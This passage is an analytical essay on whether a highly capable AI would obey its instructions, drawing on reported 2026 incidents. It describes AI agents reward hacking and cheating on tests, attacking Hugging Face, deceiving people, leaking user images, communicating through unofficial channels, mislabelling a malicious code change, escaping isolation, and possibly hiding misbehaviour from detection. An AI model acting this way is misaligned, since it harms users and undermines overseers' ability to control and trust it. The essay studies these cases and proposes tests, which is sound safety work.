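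The same model had become less likely to leave hard tasks unfinished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI finds it difficult to get both qualities at once. The same difficulty would affect medical research. A system that gave up after its first hundred compounds failed would never cure pancreatic cancer, but one that never gave up might go past a limit set for good reason.

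OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model behaved deceptively. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary testing can keep an unreliable system out of important work. But OpenAI found other problems late. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several, including more than 50 cases in which OpenAI's agents posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites.

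### What kind of disobedience this was

Doing what somebody asks can mean following the words, following the intention, only answering questions, or stopping on command. In all these cases the agents failed to follow the intention, since no tester wanted an agent to hack Hugging Face or invent people. The agents also disobeyed the words in some cases but not in others.

| Case | Did the agents break explicit instructions? |
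|---|---|
| Sol's cheating in METR's tests | Sometimes; other cheats only exploited faults in the test |
| Hugging Face | Yes |
| AISI's runs on the live internet | Mostly no; nobody had told the agents not to deceive people |
| AISI's simulations with Astra | Yes, in some runs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear from the published accounts |

In Russell's example, the system takes the request too literally. The agents at Hugging Face pursued a passing score instead of following either the words or the intention of their request. The rules were already clear, so a more carefully worded request would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

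None of this counts against a system that only answers questions, because every model in these tests could take actions. Karnofsky and Bengio could fairly cite the incidents as reasons to build tools instead of agents. But the incidents also show that a tool would need very secure containment, since OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents.

There has been much less testing of whether AI systems stop on command. AISI ended its runs quickly. In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But switching a program off from outside doesn't show whether it would have stopped when told to.

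The agents at Hugging Face showed little sign of self-preservation as an instrumental goal. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some simply decided to wait. However, these agents had only a few days' work ahead of them, while a cure might take years.

### Three explanations

The idea that the agents pursued their assigned task too literally explains AISI's runs fairly well but the Hugging Face attack badly. AISI says that its agents acted to complete the challenge, and they had a goal and no rule against deceiving people. OpenAI similarly calls the Hugging Face attack a by-product of attempts to solve the test, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an agent that took its instructions literally would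 have used only the permitted flaw, and an agent that cared only about its own score would not have given it up for others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Another explanation is that the tests were faulty. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

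The missing safeguards also mattered. The models OpenAI's customers use have standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, restoring these instructions and the rest of the customer set-up cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is good news for ordinary users, but it also shows that much of the good behaviour depends on instructions and software that someone can remove.

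But faulty tests can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for customers, also fell short in tests. And a human security tester given an impossible assignment would normally report that it was impossible.

Impossible tasks are also common in medicine. Chemists looked for a drug against RAS for decades, and for most of that time nobody knew whether one could exist. A disease-curing system would often have to decide whether a task was hard or impossible. Better-designed tests would not make the system safe if it responded to every failure by looking for a way around the rules.

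Yudkowsky and Soares would be most worried by the explanation that training had given the models unwanted aims. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing of surrounding computers became more common during the training runs behind the research model. Agents also learned to communicate through unofficial channels. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of these behaviours.

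That is decent evidence that training taught the models bad habits, but weaker evidence that they have aims that continue after a task ends. Nearly all the agents whose motives were classified were trying to learn about the scorer. Two-thirds also had a broader interest in credentials or infrastructure, but these help with almost any goal, so we can't tell whether the agents sought them only for the test. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw agents reason about tampering with the records of their own work, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. However, one agent gave a malicious code change at Hugging Face a harmless-sounding description. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's review of its own records, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

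The explanations are compatible, and a combination is more convincing than any one alone. Training probably taught the agents that getting around obstacles is rewarded. Broken tasks then gave them obstacles they could not overcome honestly, and the missing safeguards left them free to try other methods. The agents seem to have treated passing the check as the goal, whether for themselves or for the group, and there is no clear sign that they had any further aim.

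### What a far more capable system might do

A far more capable system might behave better, because it could recognise an impossible task sooner and would understand more clearly what people wanted. Developers can also stop rewarding misbehaviour once they find it. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further, with rewards for staying within the scope of its task.

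A more capable system might also hide its misbehaviour better. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer problems, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. A clean record from a very capable system could therefore mean either that it behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour.

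The 2026 cases can't settle whether a disease-curing AI would do what it is asked, because they involve only models that people caught misbehaving. They also come mostly from hacking tests, which reward breaking in. A model that analyses tumour samples might have fewer opportunities to misbehave, or it might misbehave in the same ways. Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% don't form a trend that should be extended to a disease-curing system.

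Some measurements would help to tell the explanations apart:

- Give the same agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same safeguards. If the violations disappear on the solvable tasks, the tests were mostly to blame.
- Add explicit limits, and give full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If violations then become very rare, the agents had mainly lacked clear instructions or an honest way out.
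- Train two copies of a model, one with the faulty tasks that rewarded cheating and one without them. If only the first copy breaks rules later, those rewards were the cause.
- Offer agents chances to gain money, access or computing power that would not help with their task. If they take them, they have aims beyond the task.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour stems from particular training runs, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. That requires access to a company's training records. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not even query the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

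A simpler, more direct test would be to tell an agent to stop halfway through a task that it could still finish, and count how often it obeys. Testers should do this both when the agent has reason to think someone is watching and when it doesn't. As with rare side effects, ruling out rare disobedience would take many trials. Testers would need about 30,000 without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent ignores the order less than once in 10,000 times.
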